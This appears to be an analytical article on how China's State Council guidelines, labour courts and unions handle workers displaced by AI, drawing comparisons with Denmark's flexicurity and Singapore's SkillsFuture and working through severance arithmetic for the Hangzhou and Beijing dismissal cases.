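When employers don't retrain people whose work AI takes over, the task falls to governments. Ernst told Chen that governments should act in three areas. The first is social protection that helps people find new work and replaces some of their lost income. The second is social dialogue, in which workers' representatives negotiate with companies so that staff know which tools are coming and can prepare for them. The third is faster change in education, with AI taught from secondary school to university and better lifelong learning for older people.

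### Denmark and Singapore

Ernst named two models for the first area, Denmark's "flexicurity" and Singapore's SkillsFuture.

Under flexicurity, Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can then claim up to 90 percent of their previous pay for up to two years, though a cap leaves people on middle or high wages with a much smaller share. In return, claimants must look for work, meet advisers and take part in training or job placements.

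Denmark tested these duties in 2005–06. Job centres in two counties used dates of birth to assign about half of newly unemployed people to a more intensive programme, with an early job-search course and frequent meetings. Graversen and van Ours (2008) found that the median spell of unemployment was 11.5 weeks for this group and 14 weeks for the others. But Gautier and colleagues (2018) found that non-participants in those counties took longer to find work than similar people elsewhere. Participants had apparently taken some of the jobs that non-participants would have got. If AI reduces the number of vacancies, helping people search may mostly change who gets the remaining jobs.

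SkillsFuture gives Singaporeans aged 25 and over a S$500 credit for approved courses. In 2024, the government gave those aged 40 and over another S$4,000 for courses more closely linked to jobs. The effect of the original credit is hard to measure because everyone above the age limit became eligible at the same time. Researchers could measure the effect of the larger grant by comparing people just over 40 with people just under 40.

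In a Swiss experiment with similar vouchers, Schwerdt and colleagues (2012) found no average effect on earnings or employment a year later. People with little education seemed to benefit most from the vouchers but were the least likely to use them.

Unlike Denmark, China makes dismissal difficult by law and offers less support after a job loss. To claim unemployment benefit, a person must have lost a job involuntarily after at least a year of contributions, so a graduate who has never found a job does not qualify.

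### What the October guidelines require

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and jobs, dated 16 October 2026 and published on 23 October. According to Xinhua's summary, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), they contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs; adopting AI in ways that preserve employment; skills; employment services; workers' rights and social security; and monitoring risks.

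The official text is addressed to provincial governments and ministries, so it creates no new legal duties for employers. Some of the main protections are also worded more strongly than others.

| Measure | Who should act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI first in hazardous or understaffed jobs | Officials | A priority, with no penalty for ignoring it |
| Tell affected workers before a large deployment and help them change jobs | Employers | Encouragement only |
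| Assess the risk to jobs when reviewing certain AI projects | Officials | An instruction |
| Offer displaced workers advice, training and job referrals | Public employment services | An instruction, for those who qualify |
| Respect rights to pay, rest and safety | Employers | Already binding under labour law |

The State Council's "unemployment buffer period" includes advance notice and help with changing jobs. The *Beijing News* explained in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) that the guidelines set neither the length of this period nor the level of pay during it. It described a subtitle translator in Guangdong, surnamed Guo, whose company had given all its translation and checking to AI. She negotiated a month to keep working while she looked for another job. A customer service worker at the online retailer JD.com also had time to adjust, and he stayed at the company as an AI trainer.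 His nearly ten years of experience helped him find and correct mistakes in the chatbot's answers.

The risk assessments could have more force because they take place before a project starts. They are compulsory only for projects that need market-access review and could cause large job losses, and the State Council has not yet defined "large". Such a review can stop a project. Officials in Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by November 2025, and they suspended a virtual power plant platform partly because it would support too few local jobs. However, that case did not involve AI replacing existing workers.

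The State Council also wants industry and agriculture to make more use of human-machine collaboration, which in practice means hybrid workflows. Jiangsu province is going further by exploring a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries, but has not published a figure.

The guidelines call for universities and vocational colleges to adjust their courses faster and add short AI programmes. They also encourage graduates, rural migrant workers and unemployed people to join AI training. Local schemes differ in how closely they tie this training to jobs. Shanghai offers a 40-hour course for people who promote AI tools, with at least half of the teaching in person. Shenzhen supports lead companies that can bring in at least five other firms and offer 300 jobs between them. The Shenzhen approach seems more useful to someone who has lost a job because it ties training to job openings.

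### Dismissals blamed on AI

The Labour Contract Law sets the protections that are binding on employers. Article 40 allows a company to dismiss someone with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. The employee also receives severance, normally a month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the company owes twice the severance.

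The Beijing case concerned a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In 2024 his employer switched to automated collection with AI, abolished his department and dismissed him under Article 40. An arbitration panel and two courts ruled for him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They reasoned that a major change has to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, but this company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive. The company also couldn't prove that it had discussed a new contract with him.

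A technology company in Hangzhou paid a man surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of language models. When the output no longer needed checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him after he refused. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the intermediate court found no major change in the legal sense, such as a relocation or merger. The court also considered the pay cut too large for the offer to be reasonable.

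Zhou won a little over 260,000 yuan. The company had offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. If that offer was ordinary severance plus a month's pay in place of notice, the severance was about 287,000 yuan. Doubling it would leave about 262,000 yuan to pay beyond the offer, which matches the award. The award equals about ten and a half months of his old salary, so a company that no longer needed anyone in the post would recover it within a year. The ruling therefore makes replacing workers more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The law also lets a wrongly dismissed worker ask for the job back, but the published cases ended in compensation.

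The rulings leave companies other ways to end contracts. Article 36 allows a company and a worker to do so by agreement. Article 41 allows mass layoffs after "major technological innovation", and Shen Jianfeng, a law professor, argues that this covers replacement by AI. But Article 41 applies only to cuts of at least 20 people or 10 percent of staff, so a firm that wants to replace three people out of 100 can't use it. The company must also first try changing contracts, hear the views of the union or all employees, and report its plan to the labour authorities. In *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), the lawyer Yu Yue told the *Workers' Daily* that few companies have used Article 41 for AI because the standards are unclear and the procedure is demanding.

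Courts may also come to let employers use Article 40 to dismiss workers replaced by AI. In a case published in June 2026, a Guangzhou appeal court ruled for a graphic designer surnamed Wei, whose employer said AI could do his work. Judge Chen Shiyuan explained in another *Workers' Daily* report, *公司以"AI替岗"裁员违法吗？法官详解* (2026), that courts must decide such cases one by one. They should first ask whether AI's takeover of that job in that industry had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should then ask whether the job's function had disappeared for good and whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed. Wei's company failed this test because it still needed designers. A company with no related work left might pass the second part, but employers will find it increasingly hard to argue that AI was unforeseeable.

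A struggling company could also have a stronger case. According to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), the Hangzhou court noted that Zhou's employer had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties. This matters because weak sales and AI often contribute to the same job cuts.

The reach of the rulings is also unclear. The court designated Zhou's case as a model that other courts can follow, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), but such cases guide Chinese judges without binding them. Courts also choose which cases to publicise, so a run of victories doesn't show how often workers win, and most people who accept a poor offer never go to court. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, argues in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the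 state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so.

### The push to adopt AI

The Chinese government wants to protect jobs, but it also wants AI to spread quickly. Under its AI Plus policy (2025), use of applications such as agents and smart terminals should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Friedman considers it inconsistent for leaders to seek dominance in AI and then object when companies use it to replace workers.

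The two aims are compatible in principle, because a company can contribute to the 90 percent target by giving agents to its existing staff. Geopolitechs notes that the AI Plus policy also includes employment-risk assessments and calls for a suitable level of automation in manufacturing.

Protecting workers is difficult in practice because AI adoption has a numerical target and a deadline, and worker protection has neither. For example, a local official might be able to approve an AI project that would help meet the 2027 target but might eliminate 200 jobs two years later. The adoption will appear in next year's figures, but the job losses may appear only as vacancies that employers don't advertise. The guidelines' plans for a special survey of AI's effect on jobs and for better data-sharing could help if the results affect how superiors judge that official.

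### Does protection slow adoption?

Protecting workers can make AI easier to adopt when it depends on their knowledge. Zhou's work helped improve the models that later took over his job. Anyone who saw this would have a reason not to report a model's mistakes or share how to fix them. The JD.com worker had a reason to share what he knew, because his experience led to a new post. Shi Guoqiang, the judge in Zhou's case, said that capital and employees should share the gains from technology, according to the *Zhejiang Daily*'s *从"人机之争"到"人机协作"* (2026). A fair test of this argument would compare adoption at companies that guarantee jobs with adoption at similar companies that don't.

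Some types of protection reduce productivity more than others. Suppose an AI system would save a company 6 million yuan a year in wages. A three-month buffer period on full pay would delay the saving, at a one-time cost of 1.5 million yuan. A minimum share of human work, like the one Jiangsu is exploring, could cost much more. If AI could remove 90 percent of the labour in a process but people had to keep 40 percent of the hours, the company would lose a third of the possible saving every year, and more as AI improved.

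The stronger objection is that companies will protect existing staff and stop hiring. The court rulings add little to the direct cost of a new recruit. An unlawful dismissal after three years would add three months' pay in severance. If the employer sees a 30 percent chance that AI will make the job unnecessary at that point, the expected cost is 0.9 months' pay over 36 months, or 2.5 percent of wages. But the extra severance grows with every year of service, so a company that needs fewer people has good reason to keep its longest-serving staff and leave junior posts empty.

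The Chinese government has reportedly begun warning employers, especially technology companies, against cutting jobs as they adopt AI, according to Energy Connects. These warnings may add to the pressure to freeze hiring instead of dismissing people, because they discourage layoffs more than hiring freezes, which are harder to see.

Companies can also avoid the law by hiring fewer people as employees. Li Qiang of Zhaopin predicts that firms may keep only about 40 percent of core and technical posts as full-time jobs and rely on flexible workers for much of the rest. People without an employment contract can't sue for unlawful dismissal. Stronger rules for employees could therefore leave more workers with no protection, unless the state also improves social insurance for flexible workers, which is another of the October tasks.

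Buffer periods and public retraining seem less likely than high dismissal costs to have this effect, particularly if the government pays for part of them. They spread the cost of change beyond the company that employs someone when AI takes over the work. The Danish model has the same main attraction, but Denmark's benefits are expensive and China would need years to build anything similar.

### How much say workers have

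Chinese workers can't form independent unions. Every legal union belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, and managers often strongly influence their company's branch. Under the Labour Contract Law, employers must consult staff and the union on rules that directly affect pay, working hours, safety or training. They must also tell the union before dismissing someone and consider any objection, but neither duty lets workers block the purchase of an AI system.

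In a recent case, a union's objection did not save a worker's job but later helped the worker in court. A company told its cashier, surnamed Kang, that automated finance software had made the post unnecessary, and it ruled out a transfer before any real negotiation. The company's own union objected in writing that management had skipped the required consultation, but management went ahead anyway. The court cited the objection when it ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Kang another 78,000 yuan, according to Shuimu (2026), a Yantai news site. Shuimu reported that Yantai's intermediate court had released the case, while the *Beijing Daily* (2026) attributed what appears to be the same case to a district court in Shenzhen.

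The federation wants more influence. Its newspaper, the *Workers' Daily*, argued in a June 2026 editorial that unions and workers' representatives should have a greater say, and that the state shouldn't leave decisions to use AI to cut labour entirely to the market. This was unusually blunt for an official paper. Sun's research for Chatham House found that companies excluded workers from important decisions about AI. Sun recommended regular consultation on new tools, leading to negotiated agreements on how to use them.

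Ernst stressed that workers should understand new tools and have time to prepare, and this form of social dialogue is easier to achieve in China than real bargaining. An insurer could tell its service staff six months ahead which questions a chatbot will take over, and let them test it and choose their retraining. Real bargaining would also cover how many people keep their jobs, who gets the savings and whether the chatbot should be used at all. The October guidelines call for better consultation on workers' rights but give unions no power to delay a deployment until those questions are settled.
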